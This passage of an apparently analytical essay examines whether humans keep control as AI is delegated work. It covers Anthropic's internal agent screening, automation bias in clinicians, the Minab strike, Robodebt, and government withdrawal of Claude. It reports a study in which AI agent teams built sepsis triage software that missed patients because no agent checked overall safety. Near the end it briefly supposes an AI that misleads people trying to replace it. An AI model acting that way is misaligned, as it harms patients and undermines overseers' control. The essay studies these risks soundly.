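This is good evidence that agents working for different people can produce a result that is bad for the group, without any of them pursuing aims of its own. It is weaker evidence on whether competition forces people to delegate, because the users couldn't choose to do the work themselves. There were also no human teams for comparison, and people sharing a budget stall and quarrel too.

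The gaps were often fixable too. In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate across all scenarios from about 70 to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's 84 per cent. In the budget setting, adding a lead agent to direct the others helped at every team size. But the clinic's fix requires someone who can instruct every agent, and a lead agent gives one more AI system authority over work that people have already delegated. If companies respond to conflicts between agents by putting one system in charge of them all, competition between users could indirectly lead to more delegation.

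### What an AI company has handed over

AI developers are a useful place to look for this effect because they face strong competition and understand their own tools well. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures about its own work. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

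Anthropic is also handing more of its research to Claude. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that, by the company's own measurements, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from about 1 per cent early in the year. Claude also worked with people on more than 90 per cent of the research. It wasn't fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured, and people still chose most of the goals.

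About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. The company said it screened every action before an agent carried it out, and that it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000. That volume required screening more than 370 decisions every second, so software must do nearly all of it.

METR, an independent evaluator, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building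 AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other developers' models.

METR's visit also shows how hard it is for outsiders to see how much a company has delegated. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it did so because the information could "accelerate other AI developers". That may well be true, but developers in the review game could cooperate more easily if they knew how much their rivals had delegated, and competition gives each a reason to hide it.

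The delay can be long even for an evaluator with good access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded in November that the company's models of 15 July might plausibly have crossed its early warning threshold already. AI companies can release several models in the almost four months between those dates. Publishing figures regularly, as Anthropic plans to do, would shorten the delay if its rivals did the same and outsiders could check the figures.

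### Competition or plain usefulness?

Competition and usefulness are hard to separate, because a company loses customers to a rival that uses AI only if the AI helps the rival. If companies could decide together, those that delegate because competition forces them to would agree to delegate less, while those that delegate simply because the AI is useful would carry on.

Programmers seem to be handing coding over to AI mostly because it is useful. By early 2026, many were turning down paid experiments that would have required them to do some tasks without AI. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. An engineer would want that help even if Anthropic had no competitors.

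Competition better explains why companies hurry, and perhaps what happens to code review. If Claude writes code faster than people can read it, human review delays everything. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that this had already happened. A company without rivals could let the code wait. Anthropic uses an automated reviewer to read proposed changes, and found that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Automating review can therefore improve it, but also makes it easier for a company in a hurry to do without human reviewers.

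Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated on their pace. The AI company employees' appeal to the US government in July also suggests that competition influences the pace, since people happy with the race would have little reason to ask for the means to slow everyone down. Still, companies may find it convenient to blame their rivals, and Anthropic's introduction to the figures doesn't say how much each would change.

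Better evidence would come from the mistakes that human reviewers catch. A company that drops review because review has become useless should be able to show that its reviewers were finding almost nothing the software had missed. If reviewers were still finding serious faults and the company dropped review soon after a competitor released a faster product, competition is the more likely reason. Companies could record what reviewers catch now, though they might not want to publish it.

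Researchers could also compare insurers with public bodies that do similar work but have no rivals, such as benefits offices. If competition is the main cause, the insurers should drop human review sooner, even when both have equally good software and similar budgets. If the public bodies drop it just as soon, agreements between competitors won't do much to keep people involved, and the people who set public budgets will matter more.

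## Do human supervisors keep control of automated decisions?

An employer who resists the pressure to cut human review could still lose control of decisions if reviewers keep the formal power to decide but almost always let the software's answer stand. Reviewers may trust the software too readily, no longer know how to do the work themselves, have too little time, or assume that catching mistakes is someone else's responsibility.

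Reviewing individual decisions is also different from overseeing the system that makes them. A hospital could let software read scans without anyone checking each reading and still keep control, if someone regularly compared the readings with what patients turned out to have and could switch the software off. People can also correct hundreds of individual mistakes without changing the system that keeps making them.

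### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can make people follow bad advice or miss problems the machine didn't flag.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured how often 46 physicians followed bad advice. They gave 736 answers to clinical questions, both unaided and with advice from a language model. The advice raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. But when a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer about 35 per cent of the time. This rate depended heavily on whether the advice came with a supporting citation.

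| | Physician was wrong and took correct advice | Physician was right and took wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with a citation | 77% | 65% |
| Advice without one | 34% | 8% |

A useful supervisor treats good and bad advice differently. Without citations, the physicians were 26 percentage points more likely to take good advice than bad, but with citations the difference was only 12 points. The citations seem to have made them more trusting in general rather than better at telling which advice to trust.

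The sample was small, so the 35 per cent figure could plausibly be anything from 22 to 49. The questions with cited advice may also have differed in other ways from those without it. Nobody's health depended on the answers, which could have made the physicians more careless or more willing to experiment.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested automation bias in pathology experts, who judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25 per cent of a tissue sample and then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, 29 times correctly and 38 times wrongly. The wrong switches were about 7 per cent of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. This figure can't be compared with the physicians' 35 per cent, which is a share of only the cases where the physician was right and the model wrong. Time pressure didn't make the experts switch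 wrongly more often, but when they did so under time pressure, their estimates were further off. The numbers were too small for more than a descriptive analysis.

Explaining an AI's reasoning to human supervisors doesn't reliably help them catch its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning didn't remove the effect. It also describes several trials in which doctors working with AI did no better overall than the AI alone.

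This can happen even with a competent reviewer. Suppose software decides 1,000 claims and gets 200 wrong. A caseworker corrects 60 per cent of the mistakes, or 120, and wrongly overturns 4 per cent of the 800 correct decisions, or 32, which leaves 112 mistakes. The vendor then improves the software so that it gets only 50 wrong. At the same rates, the caseworker now corrects 30 mistakes and adds 38, which leaves 58, eight more than if she had not reviewed the claims.

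Accuracy becomes a weaker reason for a caseworker to review every decision as the software improves. But the caseworker may also be the only person who would notice if an update suddenly made the software worse, and counting mistakes in an ordinary month doesn't measure the value of that.

### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who rarely does the work herself may get worse at it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study from Poland by Budzyń and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*. They studied endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible polyps on the screen. The doctors still did some colonoscopies without the AI, so the researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before it arrived with those from the three months after.

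*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors did 1,443 colonoscopies without AI, 795 before AI was introduced and 648 after. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. The drop was six percentage points, with a plausible range of about 1.6 to 10.5.

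The study measured an outcome that matters to patients, and the doctors were experts. But examinations were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Three months is also a short time, and the review found no other study that directly tested whether doctors lose skill after using AI. Randomised trials had suggested that the AI helps doctors find more polyps while it is switched on, but *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that more recent studies of everyday practice have questioned this benefit.

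Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing control. Most drivers can't navigate by the stars, but they can still tell when their satnav has sent them to the wrong town. The colonoscopy case is more worrying because doctors may lose the skill they need to notice what the AI missed. A doctor who can't spot a polyp herself can't tell whether an unmarked screen means the bowel is healthy or the AI missed one.

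### Letting a chatbot decide

People also supervise AI in private life, when they ask a chatbot what to do and then decide whether to do it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really theirs, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Two of the four researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

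Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But at a rate of one in a thousand, a service handling 100 million conversations a day would have 100,000 cases a day. The risk was greatest in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In one pattern, users asked for romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. The AI supplied the wording, emojis and timing, and users appeared to send the messages almost unchanged. Some users who had sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

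In conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases of this kind of dependence became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users also gave conversations with such cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that judged its chatbot by short-term ratings could mistake dependence for good service.

The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. Sharma and colleagues don't know why the cases became more common, and a change in who chose to leave ratings could explain the increase. They also studied only one company's product, and two of the four researchers worked for that company.

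### Too little time: the strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157 dead, and Iranian state media reported 182.

American forces were choosing targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams worked at once, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on a single target. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check that a target is legitimate.

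Journalists blame the Minab strike on several failures. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that relied on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that military records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, that Maven recommended it as a target, and that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

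In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Semafor's sources blame people. This conflicts with Bloomberg's account less than it seems to, because trusting a machine too much is a human mistake. Semafor adds that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target. If so, more time would have helped only if the reviewers had used it to look at newer information.

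Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, reports in *Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'* that he said the use of AI in the strike didn't cross the company's limits.

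The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Nobody outside it can yet say who approved the target, how long that person looked at it, or whether Claude was involved. The strike might also have happened without AI, since the faulty record came first. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner without using AI, killing 290 people. The reported facts fit the idea that speed turned human approval into a formality, but they don't establish it.

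### Nobody's job

Responsibility can also disappear when many people or AI agents share a task. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine (a manager and eight programmers), all running on the same model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

The software had to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27. At $4,000 each, their treatment alone came to $108,000, or $1,080 for each of the 100 patients.

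Teams of agents caught fewer sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, about 35 for two other models, and 5 or less for the remaining two. On another task, recommending news while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so doing well on one task did not guarantee doing well on the other.

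On the sepsis task, each programmer tended to finish its own part and leave the rest alone. Teams ran the complete program on real data less often than single agents did, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to fix it when they did. Across the models, single agents had a 24-point advantage, which shrank to about 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. The same explanation worked much less well for the news recommender.

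Letting the agents chat as a group or review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification from the manager with one agent that was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any agent's code.

All five models came from Anthropic, one of them also judged the transcripts, and the researchers deliberately made the goals incompatible. The teams included no people. The results are relevant to human control mainly because people increasingly rely on AI to check AI, and a manager who sees that eight agents have approved one another's work could easily believe that somebody has checked it.

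### Robodebt

Supervision can fail for years without any AI, as it did in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which relied on a calculation anyone could do on paper. To recover overpaid benefits, the government's welfare agency compared what people had reported earning with their annual income in tax records. When the two didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the agency often divided the annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt from the result.

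Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She correctly reported no earnings while she was claiming. The tax record showed only her total of A$13,000 for the year, which the agency divided by 26 fortnights to get A$500. She then appeared to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed. Under a simplified version of the rules, in which her benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$100 a fortnight, she seemed to have been overpaid by A$200 each time. The agency would have billed her for A$2,600, although she owed nothing.

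Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people on benefits have casual or seasonal jobs. An expert who reported to the later royal commission pointed out in The Conversation that students were especially exposed to errors, because Australia's tax and academic years don't coincide.

The agency used to check about 20,000 mismatches a year by hand. By late 2016 it was sending about that many letters a week. It left people to prove they didn't owe the money, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The royal commission found that the agency "did nothing by way of investigation of discrepancies" before demanding explanations, according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). Some people paid money they didn't owe because they couldn't find the evidence or couldn't face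 the process.

The scheme began as a pilot in early 2015 and continued until November 2019. JURIST reports 470,000 wrongful debts, and Mortgage Business reports that the government unlawfully claimed A$1.73 billion from more than 400,000 people. A later government said there were more than 500,000 victims.

Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging would probably need a change in the law. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* acknowledges that victims, public servants, community groups and legal experts complained repeatedly. Members of an appeals tribunal ruled against averaging in numerous cases, but each ruling settled only one person's debt. The agency didn't appeal, so no higher court had to consider the method, and the agency kept using it for everybody else. Community Legal Centres Australia notes that several inquiries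 by oversight bodies didn't stop the scheme either.

Legal aid lawyers brought a case to the Federal Court for Deanna Amato, a former student whose tax refund the agency had taken. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone, and the court declared her debt unlawful soon afterwards. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled every debt based on averaging.

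On the ministers' part, Robodebt seems to have been an abuse of power rather than a loss of control, because they could have stopped it on any day. But the checks below them had stopped working. Caseworkers no longer investigated, the tribunal could fix only individual cases, and the scheme continued for about three years after heavy public criticism. The lawyers could also show a judge exactly where the calculation went wrong, which they might not be able to do with AI.

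### Supervision that works

People sometimes supervise machines well. In studies that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises, people relied less on an AI's wrong advice when they had to decide before seeing it. Explanations also helped, but only when checking the AI's answer was easier than working it out from scratch.

Caseworkers who decide a case before seeing the software's recommendation take about as long as they would without AI, so an employer under pressure to save money won't want this for every case. It could require it for a random sample, which would keep the caseworkers in practice and show how often they and the software disagreed.

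To keep screeners alert, airport software occasionally inserts a fake image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener then learns whether she caught it. Real bombs are so rare that she might otherwise go her whole career without finding one or learning that she had missed one. A benefits office could test its reviewers the same way by slipping a few deliberately wrong decisions into each week's files and removing them before anyone lost money.

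Someone also has to look at the results as a whole and have the authority to act on them. The agent teams did better with a safety lead, and Robodebt ended when a court considered the method itself. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is not whether a person or a machine decides, but "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

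These conditions are realistic for benefits claims, where a wrong decision can be corrected and the office can wait a day. They are much harder to meet in war, where waiting may be dangerous and nobody can reverse a strike.

### What would settle the question

Researchers could plant mistakes in real work at many organisations and record how many of them reviewers caught over several years. If reviewers kept catching most of them as the software improved and workloads grew, the claim that human supervision becomes a formality would be wrong for those jobs. If reviewers caught fewer each year, employers could test the cause by randomly assigning some reviewers more time and others regular practice without AI.

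Measuring human control requires recording how long an organisation takes to change or halt a system after the first credible warning, as well as whether staff catch individual mistakes. Australia took about five years to stop Robodebt's income averaging after government lawyers first warned about it. An office that responded to warnings faster over time would be keeping control even if its staff checked fewer files.

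For Minab, the Pentagon could answer much of the question by publishing how long reviewers spent on each target and how many of Maven's recommendations they rejected. A very low rejection rate could mean either that reviewers had stopped thinking or that the recommendations were good, so investigators would also need to check a random sample of the approved targets against information the reviewers could have obtained at the time.

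## Can institutions withdraw AI they depend on?

Institutions seldom remove an AI system that works, so there is little direct evidence of how hard removal is. In 2026, however, the US government ordered its departments to stop using Anthropic's Claude. The dispute was about contract terms, and many staff who had to give Claude up still wanted to use it.

### The order to stop using Claude

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to get its model onto the Pentagon's classified networks (Scientific American, *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using Claude for "all lawful purposes" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) quoted an official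 who admitted that rival models were "just behind" for specialised government work, which would make an abrupt switch harder.

On 27 February, President Trump told most agencies to stop using Claude immediately and gave the Pentagon six months to do so, PBS reported. The Pentagon then formally declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". A 6 March memo gave military commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

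| Institution | What it used Claude for | Time to stop | What took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Coding, by about 100 engineers | Days | OpenAI's and Google's tools |
| Office of Personnel Management | Summaries and drafting, on trial | Almost immediate | Nothing needed, it said |
| Health and Human Services | Chats and coding, by thousands of staff | Hours | ChatGPT and Gemini |
| Pentagon | Intelligence analysis, planning, targeting, coding | About seven months | Mostly rival models, sometimes Excel |

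The civilian agencies' accounts come mainly from FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. Treasury said its engineers had switched easily. The State Department's internal chatbot already ran on several models, so it could drop one. Press offices have reason to describe a switch as smooth, though, and staff at Health and Human Services described a rougher one. An agency leader told The Hill that employees had a few hours to save their work and that some lost chats and code. Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool* reports that they could still use ChatGPT and Gemini.

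FedScoop also checked 20 agencies' disclosures about their use of AI in 2025. About half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, but Treasury, with its hundred engineers, did not. A department can't plan for losing a system if it doesn't know where it uses it. Health and Human Services switched off staff access to Claude before it told its technology chiefs to start mapping their dependence on it.

### Seven months at the Pentagon

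The Pentagon had much more to undo. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, told colleagues how much they relied on one supplier with no alternative, which he called a "whoa moment" for the leadership (Fortune, 2026). The military was using Claude in the war with Iran at the time. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported in March that it would take more than a month just to begin moving those operations to another model.

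Installing a different model takes minutes, according to Scientific American, but the full replacement takes longer because security officials have to approve the new model and programmers have to rebuild the automated tasks that staff had set up. In a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times (2026), people familiar with Palantir's Maven targeting system said it contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. One contractor's chief executive said approving a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

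Some staff resisted the change. A Pentagon technologist described colleagues "slow-rolling" it, and the technology chief at one federal agency planned to delay, hoping the two sides would settle. A few people went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. This is the only case in the story of anyone replacing Claude with human work, and the official who described it thought the whole change was wasteful.

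The 180 days would have run out on 2 September, but Breaking Defense (2026) reported that by July the deadline for the whole department was near the end of September. Michael told Vincent and other reporters on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved, and that Maven had switched months earlier. In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's story, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

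So the chief executive's estimate was too pessimistic, at least for this customer, which writes its own approval rules and could speed up approval. It is harder to say whether the work got worse. Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, though he was also the official responsible for the switch. In March, a contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies automation bias, worried most about the early months, because operators would be watching for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

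### What the courts decided

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California paused the president's ban but gave the government a week to appeal before her order took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). The General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, then announced that it had restored Claude to its own chat service and its purchasing list.

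In her final ruling in August, Lin found that the supply chain label was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The ruling left the Pentagon free to drop Claude, but not to punish Anthropic by making other agencies and contractors cut ties with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

The Pentagon had also applied the label under a second law, and in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation 2–1. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing certain national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case, and on 20 November Morse wrote that the full court would probably agree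 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The Pentagon has removed Claude and, for now, can keep it out.

The government kept control of its own use of Claude throughout, because it could order the removal and make it happen. Anthropic controlled the terms and could refuse to change them. The government removed Claude for political reasons, and the delay was mostly due to technical and organisational problems. The Pentagon removed a system that its staff valued, during a war, in about seven months, which is evidence against the view that institutions are helpless once AI is embedded in their work.

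But the Pentagon never tried to do without AI. Michael concluded from the episode that it should have several models instead of one. At the conference where he spoke, another official told Vincent that he had banned his team from bringing him any work they hadn't run through AI at least once, because he wanted to force them to learn. So while the military was reducing its dependence on any one supplier, at least one office was coming to depend more on AI.

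### GPT-4o goes, returns and goes again

OpenAI had complete technical control over GPT-4o and still failed to retire it on the first attempt. On 7 August 2025, it released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without warning. Many people had built routines around GPT-4o, and some thought of it as a friend. They complained that GPT-5 was cold. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back, and later promised plenty of notice before removing it again.

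OpenAI restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT easily because it had never stopped running the model for software companies that paid for direct access. The obstacle to removing it was commercial, since the people complaining were customers who could cancel.

OpenAI tried again to withdraw GPT-4o in January 2026, giving two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on a given day, which was probably hundreds of thousands of people. The share was low partly because OpenAI offered the model only to paying customers and made a newer one the default for everyone. By then the newer models also had warmer, adjustable personalities. People protested again, but OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.

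The protests delayed OpenAI by about six months but gave users no control. A company can withdraw a system that people are attached to if it waits, makes the substitute more appealing and lets habits change. A benefits office could try the same approach to end its managers' reliance on software, though its substitute would be more expensive.

A supplier can usually withdraw an AI system much more easily than its customers can, and may do so before they are ready. Governments can also force a supplier to withdraw a system. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, and the company said this forced it to take them offline for everyone. One was widely available again by the end of the month, while the other returned only for American organisations that the government had approved, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions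 on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The models had been out for only a few days, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on them. The same order against a model that had been in use for two years would have tested customers much more severely.

### When Amazon's cloud failed

Outages are unplanned tests of dependence. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, part of Amazon Web Services failed. The service rents computing to a large share of the world's websites and companies, including AI companies. Amazon later blamed two automated programs that update the internet addresses of one of its databases. One program was running late and overwrote newer instructions with old ones. The other then deleted the old ones, which left the database with no address. Other Amazon services relied on that database, so the failure spread, and full recovery took about 15 hours.

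Payment apps, messaging services and the AI search engine Perplexity went down. Some customers of Lloyds, a large British bank, couldn't use its app, and students couldn't reach coursework on the teaching platform Canvas. Most of the affected organisations couldn't do the work by hand, but they didn't need to for just a day, so they waited.

Amazon itself could fall back on its engineers, who repaired the address by hand because the automated system couldn't correct its own mistake. Amazon then switched off both programs worldwide until it had fixed the fault. It was able to withdraw, within days, automation that it relied on because it still employed people who understood what the automation did.

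Most hospitals can fall back on paper forms and practised procedures when their computers fail. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Many British GPs went back to pen and paper, and Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Boston, postponed non-urgent operations and appointments but kept treating emergencies. Doctors were still making the decisions, so paper only had to replace the computer records. It wouldn't have helped much if software had been making the diagnoses.

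An outage is easier to cope with than the permanent withdrawal of AI, because everyone expects the system to come back. A hospital can postpone a knee operation for a day, but it can't postpone all of them for the two years it might take to train people to do work that nobody does any more.

### Measuring dependence

The benefits office, which once had forty caseworkers, shows why the length of a withdrawal matters. Suppose the office receives 400 claims each working day, a caseworker can decide 10 of them, and only eight caseworkers remained after automation. If the software stops without warning, those eight can decide 80 claims a day, and the queue grows by 320 a day. After two years of hiring and training, or about 500 working days, 160,000 people are waiting.

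Returning to forty caseworkers wouldn't clear the queue, because they could only keep up with new claims. Fifty could decide 100 more claims a day than come in, but they would need 1,600 working days, or more than six years, to catch up. In practice, the office would buy other software within weeks.

If the vendor instead gives two years' notice, the office can train people while the software still runs, and no queue builds up. An institution is in trouble when restoring the work takes longer than its notice period plus the delay that the people it serves can bear. Health and Human Services gave its staff a few hours' notice, while the Pentagon gave itself six months and needed about seven.

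All three times can be measured. The contract states the notice period, though a court or government can cut it short. The tolerable delay is a judgement about harm, and may be a week for someone who can't pay the rent. Managers are most likely to misjudge the time needed to restore the work, because they tend to count job titles. An office may employ eight caseworkers, of whom only three could still decide a difficult claim correctly. The only way to find out is to have them decide difficult claims without the software and compare their decisions with an expert's.

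The yearly week without AI that Winner's idea suggests would test the whole office at once. The office should run some of these drills unannounced, since a manager with a month's warning can borrow staff from elsewhere. It also has to define what counts as working without AI. If it forbids only the usual vendor's software, staff will reasonably open another chatbot, and the drill will test only whether the office can change suppliers.

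### Who already requires such tests

Financial regulators have gone furthest in requiring institutions to prepare for losing technology they depend on. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and similar firms to have a tested plan for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function, and to test their plans for coping with disruption at least once a year. British regulators make banks set a limit on how long each important service can be interrupted. Since March 2025, banks have had to be able to stay within that limit in severe but plausible circumstances.

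These rules cover AI that a bank relies on, but they mostly concern its suppliers. Under the EU law, a plan for leaving a supplier can involve bringing the work in-house or moving it to another company. A bank could therefore comply by replacing one AI model with another, without checking whether its staff could assess a loan without AI.

Aviation regulators come closer to testing people. Since 2019, American airlines have had to train their pilots to fly certain manoeuvres by hand, including a departure and an arrival on instruments, because regulators worried that pilots relied too much on the autopilot. Airlines can do this fairly cheaply in simulators they already own. Unlike benefits managers, pilots also risk their own lives if they lose the ability to do the job by hand.

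The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will require that a person can stop the software, but not that anyone can do the work the next day. An office with a working stop button would pass inspection even if it had no caseworkers.

### Results that would favour each position

If delegation alone can cause a loss of control, offices should do worse each year in drills without AI, even as they get better at changing suppliers. This should happen in well-run offices where nobody is hiding anything. The strongest evidence would be an institution that wanted to make its own decisions again, had no opponent, and gave up because of the cost. The Pentagon and OpenAI are not examples of this because neither wanted to stop using AI.

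Those who worry more about powerful people or misaligned AI would expect failed withdrawals to have a culprit, such as a vendor that refused to hand over data, a minister who liked the system's decisions, or an AI that misled the people trying to replace it. They would expect withdrawal to succeed when the people in charge wanted it. The Claude order fits this view fairly well, because the president and the Pentagon's leaders got their way over the objections of staff who used the model every day. However, it is only one order, and it came from an unusually powerful customer.

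The best evidence for the view that societies notice and resist would be offices that do badly in a drill or an outage and then rebuild what they had lost. The Pentagon noticed its dependence and acted on it, but corrected only its reliance on one company. Better evidence would be a ministry that learned its staff could handle only 5 per cent of claims without the software, paid to train and keep enough people to handle 40 per cent, and was still paying for them five years later even though the software had worked perfectly throughout.

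## Would people keep political power if their labour were not needed?

A ministry will keep paying for caseworkers it seldom needs only if somebody with power over it insists. Voters have that power now. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about implicit alignment, voters would lose much of it once governments no longer needed their work, taxes and military service. The closest evidence comes from how people won political rights, and from governments funded largely by oil revenue.

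### Armies, taxes and parliaments

*War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, by the sociologist Charles Tilly (1985), describes how European rulers came to depend on the people they ruled. Kings needed men, food and money to fight their rivals. To get these, they needed tax collectors, accountants and courts, which made the state larger and more capable of fighting the next war. Taxes rarely fell back after a war. In Britain they rose from 15 to 24 per cent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars.

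Where people resisted their rulers hard enough, the rulers made concessions such as guaranteed rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal, and these limited what later rulers could do. Resistance worked best when some powerful people joined in. The revolt against Charles I, which many of the gentry supported, changed English politics far more than the rebellions of the previous century.

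Tilly contrasted these states with newer ones that got their weapons and training from abroad. Rulers of the newer states had never had to bargain with the population for an army, and the army could easily dominate the rest of the country. A government that bought automated forces from an AI company would be in a similar position, though it would have to stay on good terms with the company.

Some scholars doubt that bargaining explains so much. The political scientist Deborah Boucoyannis argues that representative institutions failed where rulers were weak and their subjects bargained from strength. In her account, it took a strong ruler to make powerful people participate. John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, found that heavy taxes there had provoked revolts but hardly ever demands for democracy. So rulers' need for their subjects' money may help to produce representation but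 not be enough on its own.

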